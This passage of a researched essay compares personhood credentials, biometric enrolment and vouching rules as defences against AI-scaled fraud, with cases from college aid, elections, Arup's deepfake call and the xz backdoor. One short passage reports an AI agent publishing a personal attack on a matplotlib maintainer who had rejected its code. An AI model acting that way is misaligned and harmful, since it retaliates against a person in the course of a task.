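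The colleges' governing board voted in 2025 to require identity verification of every student, but only about half of the colleges were doing it by May 2026, partly because many applicants are under 18 and harder to verify. *Implementation of Required Digital Identity Verification* (Ferguson, Hadsell and Hayward, 2026) made it compulsory from 11 August. An application now stays in the state portal until the applicant has passed a check. Most people can use a digital driver's licence or the verification company ID.me, and the online methods follow IAL2. Those who can't verify online can do so at a college. For school pupils, the colleges can rely on data from education bodies that already hold their records. This comes close to vouching, though by an organisation. None of the measures that CalMatters or the chancellor's office describes requires applicants to find a person who knows them.

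Reported thefts of federal and state aid fell by roughly 70%. Scammers took nearly $5.6 million in federal aid and over $900,000 in state aid between January and March 2025. In spring 2026 the colleges reported losses of just under $1.5 million in federal aid and about $330,000 in state aid. At Los Rios, the share of suspect applications fell to about 12%. Compulsory identity verification had not yet begun, so it cannot explain these declines. Better filtering probably helped, but a Los Rios spokesman said it was hard to single out one cause.

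The figures also cover only the fraud that colleges discovered. *Inside California community colleges' persistent struggle to stamp out financial aid fraud* (Burke and Willis, 2026) reports that scammers are still taking hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. Some pose as homeless or underage to avoid verification, and others complete a term of real courses before stealing aid in the next. Even in the worst months, the losses came to less than 1% of the aid paid out. The board considered an application fee of up to $10, which would have cost honest applicants little and bulk applicants much more, but the chancellor's office dropped the idea as fraud declined.

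The federal government tightened its own checks over the same period. Fortune (2025) reports that the US Department of Education found 150,000 suspect identities in federal aid forms and $90 million paid to ineligible students. In June 2025, according to Higher Ed Dive, the department ordered colleges to check government-issued ID for about 125,000 first-time applicants, in person or by video call. Since April 2026 it has screened every applicant for federal aid automatically. According to IECA, an association of educational consultants, applicants it rates as high risk must take a live selfie, which software compares with the photo on their ID.

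The U.S. Department of Education says it has prevented $1 billion in student aid fraud since January 2025, and puts the figure for California at more than $171 million. Jory Hadsell of the chancellor's office told CalMatters that the 2025 federal rule had made no difference there, because most colleges were already checking IDs by video. Kiran Kodithala, who runs N2N, said there was no basis for the California figure and estimated that his own software had prevented over $34 million. The department and N2N were each estimating the effect of their own work, and nobody has independently counted the fraud that either one stopped.

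## The case for cryptographic proof of personhood

Some of the people who defrauded California's colleges submitted several hundred applications at a time. The colleges responded by checking every applicant's identity, which they would have needed to know anyway because they hand out public money. An office that invites comments on a proposed rule doesn't need to know who the commenters are, but it wants a thousand comments to come from a thousand people. According to Adler and colleagues, bots generated nearly 18 million comments when the US Federal Communications Commission asked for views in 2017 on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic.

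Personhood credentials are a proposed way for people to prove to a website that they are real without revealing anything else. An issuer, such as a government, charity or company, gives each person at most one. The holder has a different pseudonym on each site, and nobody can link the pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the sites pool their records. AI does little to help a fraudster collect hundreds of credentials, because software cannot appear in person or break well-designed cryptography.

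The invented organisation described earlier has 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them fake. If ten people are behind the fakes and 95% of the real applicants hold a credential, accepting one application per credential lets through 8,550 real applicants and at most 10 fakes. At most about 0.12% of those admitted are fake, almost the same as under vouching, and nobody has to give a name or know someone on the staff.

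These figures depend on the fakes coming from a few people who use only their own credentials. If 500 people had sent two fakes each, the limit would only halve the number of fakes, and fraudsters who rented credentials from others could evade it. Honest people also need credentials. If only one real applicant in ten had one, 900 real applicants would get in, half as many as with vouching.

Adler and colleagues also worry that, without such a tool, institutions under pressure from fakes may demand legal identification for ordinary activities and end up with a record of everything a person does online. Shortly before the paper appeared in 2024, China's police ministry and internet regulator proposed a national system to tie online activity to legal identities.

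### How a credential works

Suppose Alice enrols by satisfying the issuer, perhaps with a passport, that she is a person and has not enrolled before. Her phone then creates a private key, which is a long secret number, and calculates a public key from it. Nobody can calculate the private key from the public key in any practical amount of time. The private key stays on her phone, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials. The issuer can record that somebody has used her passport number to enrol without recording which key on the list is hers.

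Alice now wants an account on site A, a discussion site that admits only people. If she showed her public key to every site she joined, the sites could use it to link her accounts. Her phone instead sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Roughly, the phone answers random challenges that somebody without the secret would almost certainly fail, and scrambles its answers so that they don't reveal the secret. In Alice's case, the statement is that she holds the private key to one of the public keys on the issuer's list. If the list has a million keys, site A learns only that she is one of a million people.

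With this proof alone she could open fifty accounts, because the site could not tell that they were all hers. Her phone also sends a nullifier, a number that it calculates from her private key and the site's name. The same key and name always give the same number, and the proof shows that the number was calculated correctly, so she can't make one up. If she applies for a second account, site A finds the number in its records and turns her down. Sites B and C receive different numbers because their names are different, and nobody without her private key can match those numbers to the first.

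After she has joined all three, the records might look like this, with invented nullifiers:

| Party | What it has on record |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The fact that Alice enrolled, and a list of keys that includes hers |
| Site A | An account with nullifier 4F21 |
| Site B | An account with nullifier 9C07 |
| Site C | A banned account with nullifier E35B |

Site C has banned Alice for abuse. She cannot return under a new name, because her phone would produce E35B again. But the staff of sites A and B cannot find out about the ban. Unlike a cheat in the New York diamond trade, Alice starts afresh on every new site. Personhood credentials give up much of what makes closed networks safe in exchange for her privacy.

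A site might allow each person three accounts. If it accepts credentials from several issuers, someone could also open an account with each issuer's credential. Adler and colleagues accept that people may have several accounts because a sole issuer would have too much power over people who object to its methods, and because a person with three accounts can do far less damage than a person with a hundred. They also want credentials to expire, or issuers to recheck holders periodically, so that a stolen credential does not work forever.

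The calculation of a nullifier must include the site's name. Porcelli criticises PACT, a design for anonymous credentials that Mozilla announced in June 2026, because its nullifiers depend only on the credential and the time period. A nullifier calculated this way either lets sites recognise the same person or limits that person to one site per period.

### Signing without seeing

Blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented for electronic payments, do something similar with single-use tokens. The issuer signs each token without seeing it, and any site can check the signature.

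A small example shows how this is possible. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it, which undoes the signing. Alice's browser picks a token, 5, and a blinding number, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2 cubed to get 40, and sends the issuer the remainder, 7. The issuer raises this to its secret power and returns the remainder, 28. The browser divides 28 by the blinding number to get 14, which is the signature the issuer would have put on 5. Site A cubes 14, gets 5, and accepts the token.

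The issuer has seen only 7 and 28. A token of 13 with a blinding number of 4 would also have produced the 7, so the issuer cannot tell from its records which token it signed. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. To enforce the limit per person, the issuer signs only a fixed number of tokens for each person.

### Somebody has to count the people

Neither method works unless the issuer can tell whether Alice has enrolled before. Douceur showed in 2002 that without a central authority to make this check, Sybil attacks remain possible except under conditions he thought unrealistic, such as participants having nearly equal resources. The authority may have many offices but must keep a single consistent record.

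Computers on a network could set each other puzzles and admit whoever solves one, but a party with a hundred times as much computing power as the others could solve a hundred and gain a hundred identities. They could also admit anyone whom two existing participants vouch for, but then any two accomplices who got in could vouch for as many invented participants as they liked.

A central authority also has drawbacks. According to Porcelli, SybilGuard's designers, whose defence relies on social networks, conceded that an authority could easily control Sybil attacks by issuing credentials against government-issued numbers. But they thought it would be hard to establish one body that everyone in the world trusts, and expected demands for sensitive information to scare people away.

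Personhood credentials therefore need a guardian of the kind Shapiro described, and that guardian's failures may be hard to see. A dishonest issuer could add keys that belong to nobody, and on a private list those keys look the same as real ones. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta reports that the founder of Humanity Protocol, a commercial issuer, admitted in leaked audio from 2025 that the network had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million "Human IDs" as human. DiResta, who helped write the 2024 paper on personhood credentials, still favours them, but wants several issuers and several ways to enrol.

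### Counting irises

Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded World under the name Worldcoin. The project enrols people with the Orb, a sphere that photographs the face and irises. The system turns the iris image into a numeric code, checks that nobody with that code has enrolled before, and issues a World ID. Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, says the Orb deletes its data after the check and leaves an encrypted copy on the user's device. The system splits the codes into protected fragments.

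Iris scans suit counting people because nearly everybody has irises and can't easily replace them. For the same reason, leaked iris data is harder to remedy than a stolen password. Jain, Vance-Law and colleagues (2023) objected in *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* that World then kept iris data on central servers, and that its team and investors would receive a quarter of its tokens. They also reported that World had reprimanded Orb operators in several regions for trying to fake scans and for stealing tokens from the people they scanned. World has since changed how it stores the data, but the system still depends on operators being honest.

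World's sign-up figures include many people it has not verified. In April 2025 it announced 26.1 million World IDs, but only 12.35 million of the holders had been scanned by an Orb, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs*. In February 2026 Biometric Update, a trade publication, counted nearly 40 million app users and just over 17 million verified people. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that by April the company claimed about 17.9 million verified people, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. An American employer that required a World ID today would therefore turn away almost everyone. The worldwide total is three times the 6 million sign-ups of July 2024, but under 2% of the company's goal of one billion.

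Regulators have slowed World's growth. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) lists orders against the project in several countries. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told World to stop scanning after finding that it collected more face and iris data than it needed. A year later, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had gathered there. In October 2025, the Philippine privacy commission ordered it to cease operations. The Kenyan court and the Philippine commission both based their decisions on consent, which they considered invalid because World had offered people cryptocurrency to enrol. If other courts agree, World will have to find another way to persuade people to visit an Orb. Adler and colleagues note that some countries have lifted earlier restrictions.

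A single worldwide register of irises would also be valuable to governments. *The Orb's Eye*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, points out that whoever controlled the Orbs could track people across borders, and that hostile states might tamper with the devices or covertly acquire World IDs.

### Building on state identity

A 2024 EU law requires every member state to offer its residents at least one free digital identity wallet, an app that holds official identity data, by December 2026. Each set of data must be unique within its country. According to Porcelli, a European Commission discussion paper accepts that proof of holding such data would be enough to show that a user is human, as long as some limit prevents reuse.

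But a website can't simply ask for that proof. A wallet that presents its credential in the ordinary way gives every site the same recognisable data, which sites could use to track its owner. And from 24 December 2026, only registered organisations may query a wallet. Few small publishers would register just to keep out bots.

Porcelli proposes the Clear Human Web, which puts one registered issuer between the wallets and the websites. Suppose each person can get 50 tokens a month. Alice's wallet shows the issuer that she holds valid identity data, without sending her name or birth date as separate items. It also sends a pseudonym created for this issuer. The issuer checks the data, records the pseudonym and blind-signs 50 tokens. When Alice opens site A, her browser sends a token, which the site verifies before letting her read for the rest of the session. She does the same at sites B and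 C. The tokens are random numbers with nothing in common except the issuer's key, so the three sites can't tell from them that the same person has visited. The issuer knows when she collected her tokens but not where she used them.

Alice can open at most 50 sessions on any one site that month. If a site accepts a second issuer with a limit of 30, she can open up to 80, because the issuers' limits add up. Unlike a nullifier, a token doesn't let the site recognise her when she returns, so if she misbehaves, the site can end her session but can't refuse her next token. The issuer could refuse her more tokens, but it never learns what she did.

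The European wallets can't yet enforce even the monthly limit. Porcelli found on 31 October 2026 that the current specifications let people delete a pseudonym and create another, so Alice could get 50 more tokens from the issuer. Zero-knowledge proofs would hide more from the issuer, but the EU's model wallet app does not enable them, and the published method reveals at least one detail about the holder. Existing specifications for these proofs also omit per-site pseudonyms. Porcelli therefore presents a single identity per person on each site as a goal for later versions.

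A simpler scheme for checking ages is further along. A provider issues batches of proofs that someone is over a certain age, and sites don't have to register to accept them. In April 2026 the European Commission urged member states to make the scheme available by the end of the year. British Columbia already issues a credential similar to the one Adler and colleagues propose.

Because people enrol with state-issued identity data, a government that ran the issuer or obtained its records could find out who held tokens, though not what they read. It could also stop a person from collecting more tokens by revoking their identity data. Residents without this data or a suitable phone could not enrol.

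DiResta's larger worry is that credentials will spread beyond their original purpose. The US government introduced the Social Security number in 1936 to keep track of pension payments, and the card stated that people should not use it for identification. The tax authorities adopted the number in 1962, and from 1970 banks had to collect it. Americans also seem to want to limit where credentials are used. In a survey that DiResta ran with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in November 2025, more than 75% of respondents said they would use them for financial or medical services, but only about 25% would for social media. Yet anonymous proof would be most useful on social media, since banks must know their customers' names anyway.

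### Counting people who meet or know one another

The computer scientist Bryan Ford proposed a way to count people without documents or biometrics. At what he called a pseudonym party, people gather in one place, and each of them leaves with one token. If every party takes place at the same time, nobody can attend two. The method relies on each person having only one body, which AI doesn't change. But everybody has to turn up at a fixed hour, and again whenever the tokens expire. Somebody also has to make sure that the organisers don't keep extra tokens for themselves.

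Adler and colleagues mention these parties as a way to choose the first members of a web of trust, in which people who have already enrolled vouch for others. BrightID, for example, tries to determine whether each user is unique by analysing an anonymous map of users' connections. Proof of Humanity, a blockchain register of people, requires applicants to post a video of themselves and have an existing member vouch for them. It had roughly 17,000 members in 2022.

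Web-of-trust systems are better at confirming that a person exists than that the person has enrolled only once. Alice's colleagues might honestly vouch for her under one account and her climbing club under another. Adler and colleagues suggest adding a biometric check to catch such duplicates, but that might put off people who chose a web of trust to avoid biometrics. Jain and colleagues are more optimistic about networks of people and organisations that verify one another, but they also concede that peer vouching is open to Sybil attacks and say that members must be able to withdraw a vouch.

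Enrolment through acquaintances is therefore a form of vouching, and the cryptography only lets more people rely on it. Like Lewis Tappan's credit reports, a web of trust passes personal knowledge on to strangers, but it shares only the statement that someone is a person and hides who made it. An applicant no longer needs a friend at a particular company but still needs friends in the network. DiResta expects this to work in bounded communities but to shut out newcomers, dissidents and isolated people on a larger scale.

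### What a credential does not prove

None of these ways of enrolling shows that the holder is competent or honest. The Markup's impostor could have held a valid credential.

Since October 2026, Zoom's business customers have been able to use a World product to compare a participant's Orb photograph with a fresh selfie and with frames from the call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the participant's picture. This should stop someone who uses another person's face, as fraudsters did in 2024 when they tricked an employee of the engineering firm Arup into sending them more than $25 million. But the man at The Markup appears to have used his own face and another man's name, so the badge would have confirmed only that he was human. The badge also stays active for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend that to 30 days, so it may rest on a check from well before the call.

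Some of the first firms to try the product have a financial stake in World. Torpey notes that the cryptocurrency arm of one of them, Bain Capital, had bought World's tokens. Their trials are therefore poor evidence that ordinary employers want the product.

Adler and colleagues claim only that credentials limit the scale of deception. A romance fraudster with one verified dating profile can still deceive people, but can't run two hundred profiles at once. The credentials help most where harm depends on volume, as with public comments, product ratings or floods of job applications. They help much less where a single deception is enough. A North Korean worker needs only one job to get inside a company's network, and Arup lost its money in a single fraud. Institutions can also ask for other credentials, such as proof of a degree, but then they are relying on whoever awarded the degree.

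A credential also cannot prove that its holder is doing the work. Porcelli points out that a verified person may still publish a machine-written page. A verified person may also submit a machine-written job application or piece of code.

### Programs that act for a person

By design, Porcelli's system lets a program use its owner's tokens. Alice might give ten of her 50 to an assistant that reads news sites for her. The sites would receive ten valid tokens, which would not show whether she or the program was reading. If the program used up her allowance or had a session cut off for making too many requests, she would bear the consequences. A program with no human owner would have no tokens and could not get in.

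The allowance can still be large. A site that permits ten pages a minute in half-hour sessions would let Alice's program fetch up to 15,000 pages a month with all 50 tokens. A publisher that wants to stop people from copying its archive would have to set much lower limits.

Adler and colleagues go further and suggest that AI agents should be able to show that they act for a real person. If an agent caused trouble, a site could suspend its owner's credential, which would also block the owner's other agents. They expect such proof to become common even if it is voluntary, because people with nothing to hide will offer it and others will grow suspicious of agents without it.

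DiResta describes a case where proof of personhood might have helped. An AI agent under the name MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. When Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, turned it down, the agent published a personal attack on him. Whoever ran the agent was hard to trace. If matplotlib had required a credential, it could have barred that person and any agents they ran later without learning their name. The credential alone would not have let Shambaugh sue, however, because a lawsuit needs a named defendant.

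Companies have begun to build such tools. Axios reported in April 2026 that two software firms, Okta and Vercel, were working with World on ways to verify that a human had approved certain actions by AI systems. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes World's new products for banks, which also include verification of AI agents.

However, an approval may take only a tap on a phone, and it need not mean that the person has checked the work. A software project could limit each credential holder to two open proposed changes at a time, which would protect its maintainers from a single person sending hundreds. The maintainers would still have to read every change to find out whether anyone else had read it.

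## The case for vouching under written rules

Public offices that accept vouches usually check the voucher's identity and keep the name on file, whereas a web of trust hides who vouched for whom. A voucher who lies may face prosecution, and some offices limit how many people one person may vouch for. Most people pass the ordinary check with a passport or driving licence, so only those who can't need a voucher.

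The invented organisation shows why this mixture is attractive. Its identity check admitted 8,550 real applicants and 20 fakes, but turned away 450 real people. Suppose it lets anyone who fails the check bring someone to vouch for them. If 300 of the 450 real people can find a voucher, and one in 500 of the 980 rejected fakes can, it would admit 8,850 real applicants and 22 fakes in total. Fakes would make up 0.25% of those admitted, hardly more than the 0.23% under the identity check alone.

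But if one in 50 of the rejected fakes can find someone to vouch for them, about 20 more get in, doubling the number admitted, while vouching helps only 300 real people. Fraudsters can choose the easier way in, so lax vouching undoes the benefit of a strict main check. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) therefore require organisations to design alternative checks that "provide comparable assurance in aggregate".

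These arrangements are older than the recent surge in fakes. The British government published its first guidance on vouching, *How to accept a vouch as evidence of someone’s identity* (2020), two years before ChatGPT appeared, and Minnesota has let voters vouch for one another for more than 50 years. Governments created these schemes because some people lack documents, so the schemes can show how vouching works under rules but not whether AI is bringing it back.

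### What the voucher signs

The British government revised its guidance on vouching in March 2026 (*How to create a vouch as evidence of someone’s identity (1.0) pre-release*, 2026). The guidance applies to companies that create digital identities and takes effect with a new version of their rules. A voucher declares only that they know the person by the claimed name, and does not guarantee the person's character or finances.

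In one example from the guidance, Fairouz asks her social worker to vouch for her when she opens a bank account. The social worker confirms her details on a form, and the bank may ring the social worker's landline. The bank has to check the social worker's own identity and warn that a deliberately false vouch could lead to a criminal conviction. It also needs a photograph of Fairouz taken at the time of the vouch, not one she has uploaded. It files the photograph with both names, the social worker's position and how long the two have known each other, and the social worker signs and dates a declaration. Another organisation may rely on the record for up to six months.

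When someone vouches in person, by phone or by video, both people must take part. On a shared video call, The Markup's contact would have seen immediately that the candidate was the wrong man. A letter doesn't offer this protection, and the British government warns that letters are usually less reliable than secure digital vouches.

The government's specific rules for video calls cover masks, makeup, prosthetics and poor lighting, but face-swapping software falls only under a general duty to make sure that nobody has tampered with the evidence. NIST goes further and requires staff to make random requests during video calls, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of their face.

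In Britain, even a good vouch scores at most 2 out of 4 for strength, and only 1 if the company has checked the voucher's identity to a medium level of confidence. The company must separately check for signs of identity fraud.

The American guidelines, from NIST, divide the work between two roles. A trusted referee is a trained official or contractor who decides difficult cases, such as when an applicant's documents show an old name. An applicant reference is the voucher, who knows the applicant and can confirm their identity, their address or a circumstance such as homelessness. NIST has no list of approved professions for references, but the organisation must check the reference's identity at least as thoroughly as the applicant's, record how the two know each other, and explain the reference's legal liability. Any penalty comes from laws outside the guidelines.

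NIST's rules for references cover only its two lower assurance levels, and organisations generally have to accept references only for applicants under 18. An earlier draft would have required trusted referees, according to slides from Identiverse's *Understanding NIST Digital Identity Guidelines* (2023), but the final version only recommends them. Neither the British nor the American document gives figures for how many people have someone vouch for them.

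### Minnesota's limit of eight

Minnesotans can register to vote at the polling station on election day if they prove that they live in the precinct. Someone without proof of address can bring a voter registered in the same precinct, who swears under penalty of perjury to personally knowing that the applicant lives there. According to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Election Facts*, the applicant must still give a driver's licence number or the last four digits of a Social Security number. The vouch therefore replaces proof of address but not the identity check against government records.

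Minnesota's official voucher form has the numbers 1 to 8 printed beside each voucher's name, and polling station officials cross one out for every vouch (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2026). An earlier version, *Precinct List of Persons Vouching for Voter Residence on Election Day* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2014), set the limit at 15. Under the lower limit, a fraudster who wanted to register 1,000 invented people would need 125 vouchers willing to commit perjury. Staff of nursing homes and other residential facilities can vouch for any number of residents.

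Few people use the system. Alpha News' *Nearly 19,000 people used 'vouching' to register to vote in Minnesota* reports state figures showing that 18,898 people, fewer than 0.6% of voters, relied on a vouch in 2024. Of these, 13,441 were already registered and were updating their details, and only 5,457 were new to the register. The state does not record how many of the vouches came from facility staff, so its data can't show how much vouching falls outside the limit.

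Critics object that officials check these registrations against state databases only after the election. In a June 2026 letter threatening to sue, the conservative law firm America First Legal pointed out that a vouched ballot is mixed with the others, so nobody can remove it if the registration proves invalid (quoted in Lucas, 2026, *Federal Loophole Allows for Election Day Shortcut in Minnesota*). This is a real weakness, since prosecuting the voucher afterwards does not remove the vote.

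The letter also claims that the postcards counties send to confirm addresses come back undelivered more often for vouched voters, but Lucas reports no figures for this. Many people who need a vouch have just moved, so some of their postcards would probably come back even if every vouch were honest.

Neither of two official audits measured how many vouches were false. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Voter Registration* (2026) found that counties had followed the address check correctly for 99% of new applicants. But in more than a third of the hand-examined applications that the auditors reviewed, county staff had given the voter the wrong status or failed to explain their decision. These figures cover all new applicants, and the auditors did not examine the polling-station officials who take the vouches. An earlier audit counted 132 people charged with improper voting of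 any kind over five years, fewer than half of whom were convicted, according to FOX 21's *Audit Suggests Report to ID Ineligible Voters*.

In January 2026 the US Department of Justice demanded Minnesota's vouching records, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *DOJ demands more voter records from Minnesota* (2026) reported. The state refused, saying the department had shown no reason to think vouching was illegal, according to Democracy Docket's *Minnesota rejects DOJ voter data demand that targets same-day registration*.

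### Canada's faulty paperwork

Canadian officials administered a strict vouching rule badly. At the 2011 federal election, a voter without identification could vote by swearing an oath and having a voter with identification from the same polling division vouch for them. Each voter could vouch for only one person, and nobody who had been vouched for could vouch for someone else. These limits prevented the chains of accomplices that threaten a web of trust. An estimated 120,000 people, about 1% of election-day voters, voted this way.

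In the Toronto district of Etobicoke Centre, the Liberal candidate Borys Wrzesnewskyj lost by 26 votes and challenged the result in court. *Compliance Review Context* (Neufeld, 2013) reports that the judge examined records from 10 of the district's 236 polling stations and threw out 79 votes because of officials' errors, 27 of them in vouching. He voided the result. The Supreme Court of Canada reversed his decision because a majority would not discard votes over faulty paperwork unless someone showed that the voters had no right to vote.

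Harry Neufeld, a former chief electoral officer of British Columbia, then audited election paperwork across the country. Global News' *Irregularities rife in 2011 election* reports that he found serious errors in 42% of the paperwork for vouching, compared with 12% for people who registered on election day. He blamed complicated rules and the need to recruit and train 200,000 officials, most of them for a single day's work.

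The audit weakens the case for written rules, because nobody can hold a voucher responsible if the official has not properly recorded who vouched for whom. The audit did not show that vouchers had lied.

Pierre Poilievre, then the minister in charge of electoral reform, cited the audit to argue against vouching. The chief electoral officer, Marc Mayrand, told a parliamentary committee that most of the irregularities were officials' mistakes, and Neufeld disputed the minister's use of his findings, as reported in iNFOnews' *Author of report touted by Poilievre contradicts minister on voter fraud*. Parliament still abolished the old system in 2014. After that, another voter could confirm only a person's address, and the person had to show documents with their name on them.

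*Council of Canadians v HMQ* (2015) recounts that an earlier court upheld Canada's identification rules partly because people without documents could have someone vouch for them. The judge in the 2015 case still refused to suspend the new law before that year's election, and a second judge refused permission to appeal, according to Stewart McKelvey's *The Fair Elections Act and #elxn42*. In a debate recorded by openparliament.ca (2018), the next government defended vouching as a way to protect the constitutional right to vote, and Parliament restored it later that year.

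### People of some standing

A British hospital recruit with no photo ID should bring a photograph signed by "a person of some standing in their community", according to guidance from NHS Employers (2021). One objection is that such rules favour middle-class applicants, who can ask a friend who is a solicitor. A cleaner's friends who are also cleaners don't qualify to sign, even if they have known the applicant for twenty years.

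The government's 2026 vouching guidance lists nearly fifty approved positions, on the theory that people who hold them risk their reputation or job by vouching falsely. The list includes pilots, dentists and Members of Parliament, but also pub landlords, funeral directors and Post Office officials. Companies must refuse everyone else, as well as the applicant's relatives, partner and housemates, who often know the applicant best but have the most reason to lie for them.

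Vouchsafe, a certified British service, accepts vouches from relatives, close friends and coworkers, according to *Identity verification through Vouchsafe if I don't have photo ID*, a help page for credit union customers. These vouches would not count under the new guidance unless the friend or coworker held a listed position.

The usual reply to the class objection is that caseworkers can vouch. The British list includes social workers, probation officers, nurses, care home managers and the work coaches who advise unemployed people. Someone who has never met a solicitor socially may see one of these people every fortnight. But an organisation cannot vouch, because the British government wants an individual who can recognise the applicant. A homeless shelter could offer its manager or a trustee as a voucher, if one of them knew the applicant, but the volunteer who serves dinner every night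 might not qualify.

India took the caseworker idea further when it began issuing Aadhaar, a 12-digit identity number, in 2010. People without documents could go to an introducer appointed in advance by the bodies running enrolment. Introducers included teachers, postal workers, health workers and staff of local charities, and they had to have an Aadhaar number themselves. They confirmed the applicant's name and address and were legally liable if they helped someone enrol falsely. India also compared everyone's fingerprints and irises to catch people enrolling twice, so the introducer didn't have to know whether the applicant already had a number.

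Hardly anyone used an introducer. In answer to a right-to-information request in 2015, the Indian authority said that about 219,000 of the first 835 million numbers, or 0.03%, had gone to people enrolled this way. Perhaps few applicants lacked documents, or perhaps those who did could not find an introducer.

Until 2007, Canada required a passport applicant's guarantor to be a doctor, lawyer or member of another approved occupation. Now almost any adult with a Canadian passport can be a guarantor after knowing the applicant for two years. Britain requires the same period of people who vouch for passport photos. In both countries, lying to help someone get a passport is a crime. The Canadian rule still excludes people whose friends have never had passports, but a guarantor's passport gives officials a record to check, which a job title may not.

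Relying on caseworkers also conflicts with limiting the number of vouches. A social worker with sixty clients can't help most of them if she may vouch for only eight, which is presumably why Minnesota exempts facility staff from its limit. But the exemption lets one dishonest employee vouch for any number of invented residents. An institution could let caseworkers exceed the limit and audit a sample of their vouches, though Minnesota would first have to start counting those vouches separately.

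It also matters whether newcomers have an alternative to vouching. Before 1965, officials in parts of the American South required Black citizens to find a registered voter to vouch for them, though almost every registered voter there was white. The Voting Rights Act banned states from requiring this. Minnesota offers vouching as one of several ways to prove an address, so nobody has to find someone to vouch for them. The state does require everyone who votes by mail to have a witness sign, and in August 2026 its supreme court ruled that this did not violate the Act, according to Democracy Docket's *Minnesota Supreme Court upholds witness signatures for absentee ballots*. Minnesota rejected about 6,000 ballots in 2022, partly because of missing signatures.

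The record of these public schemes is only a partial guide to Hashimoto's tool for software projects, because his tool is compulsory for outside contributors. The schemes have handled small numbers of people, most of whom had some other evidence of who they were. If Canada had required a vouch from everyone who voted on election day in 2011, its officials would have had to record about 12 million vouches instead of 120,000.

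## Can a vouch or a credential be faked, bought or stolen?

Minnesota lets each voter vouch for at most eight people, and Britain warns vouchers that a deliberate lie could lead to a conviction. Both rules depend on the voucher being a real person who would rather not lie. Fraudsters can imitate a voucher, pay one, or earn one's trust by working honestly alongside them. They can also pay a real person to use their name, in which case everyone who vouches for that name is telling the truth. Personhood credentials are much harder to imitate than a voice, but people can rent them out, and the credentials' privacy protections shield those people as well as honest holders.

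### A call full of colleagues

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London engineering firm, got a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer. It asked for a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post, and the employee was suspicious. He then joined a video call with the chief financial officer and several others who, in a police account that Dezeen repeats, "looked and sounded just like colleagues he recognized". The call reassured him, but everyone else on it was fake. Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, a loss that Fortune (2024) puts at $25.6 million. He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters.

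The fake colleagues in effect vouched for the fake finance chief. Several people vouching is usually safer than one, but only if each is free to object. If three real colleagues each independently had an 80% chance of spotting an impostor, all three would miss him in fewer than one call in a hundred, whereas three colleagues supplied by the impostor would never expose him.

Other fraudsters appear to have used two voices in the same way. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that US prosecutors charged three people in November 2026 with taking about $129 million from companies. No court has convicted them, and lawyers for one of them deny the charges. In such a call, according to *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026), a supposed chief executive mentions a confidential deal, and a supposed lawyer then rings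 with the bank details. *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports a similar fraud against the bank Fideuram, which sent $108 million and had not recovered about €36 million of it.

*Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) reports that 41% of corporate security chiefs surveyed by the research firm Gartner said deepfake attacks had hit their organisations in the past year. The figure doesn't show how many organisations lost money, and it leaves out any fakes that nobody noticed.

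Listeners in Barrington, Cooper and Farid's experiment usually mistook a cloned voice for the original, so an institution should not accept a vouch because the voice sounds right. Calling the voucher back on a number already on file is much safer, and Arup's employee exposed the fraud by doing something similar. But this helps only if the institution already knew the voucher, because a number supplied by the applicant may belong to an accomplice.

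Fraudsters may also steal a voucher's account instead of imitating the voucher. In March 2026, North Korean hackers used a maintainer's stolen login details to put malicious code into Axios, a widely used programming library, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). Anyone who trusted that maintainer would have trusted the hackers' version. Personhood credentials have a similar weakness. In *People vs AI*, a discussion among cryptographers, Levine (2025) points out that a digital identity usually belongs to a device, which may not be in its owner's hands. A thief who can unlock someone's phone can impersonate them on every site that accepts their credential.

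### Trust that somebody earned

Whoever planted the xz backdoor was given access by the program's maintainer, and did not need a cloned voice or a stolen login. xz is a free file-compression program that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system, and Lasse Collin maintained it unpaid. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, reconstructs what happened from public records. In late 2021 a contributor calling themselves Jia Tan began sending Collin useful changes. During 2022 other accounts, with little or no history elsewhere, complained that the project was too slow and pressed him to add another maintainer. Collin, who had mentioned problems with his mental health, gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and by early 2023 Jia Tan could add code directly.

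In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor, which would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about a month later, after noticing that logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached only test versions of most affected systems.

A vouching rule would probably not have kept Jia Tan out. By 2023 Collin could have said truthfully that this person had sent him good work for over a year. Granovetter ranked one's own past dealings as the best evidence of all, and here somebody built up those dealings on purpose. A personhood credential would have helped only a little, because Jia Tan could have held a valid one. If one person ran both Jia Tan's account and the accounts that complained, that person would have needed other people's credentials for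 the complaints.

The attack took more than two years of writing useful code and polite emails to get into a single project. AI can't shorten the two years, but it can now write the code and the emails, so an attacker could probably build trust in a hundred projects at once. Projects can respond by continuing to check the work of people they trust, but that takes up the reviewing time that vouching was supposed to save.

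### Vouches for sale

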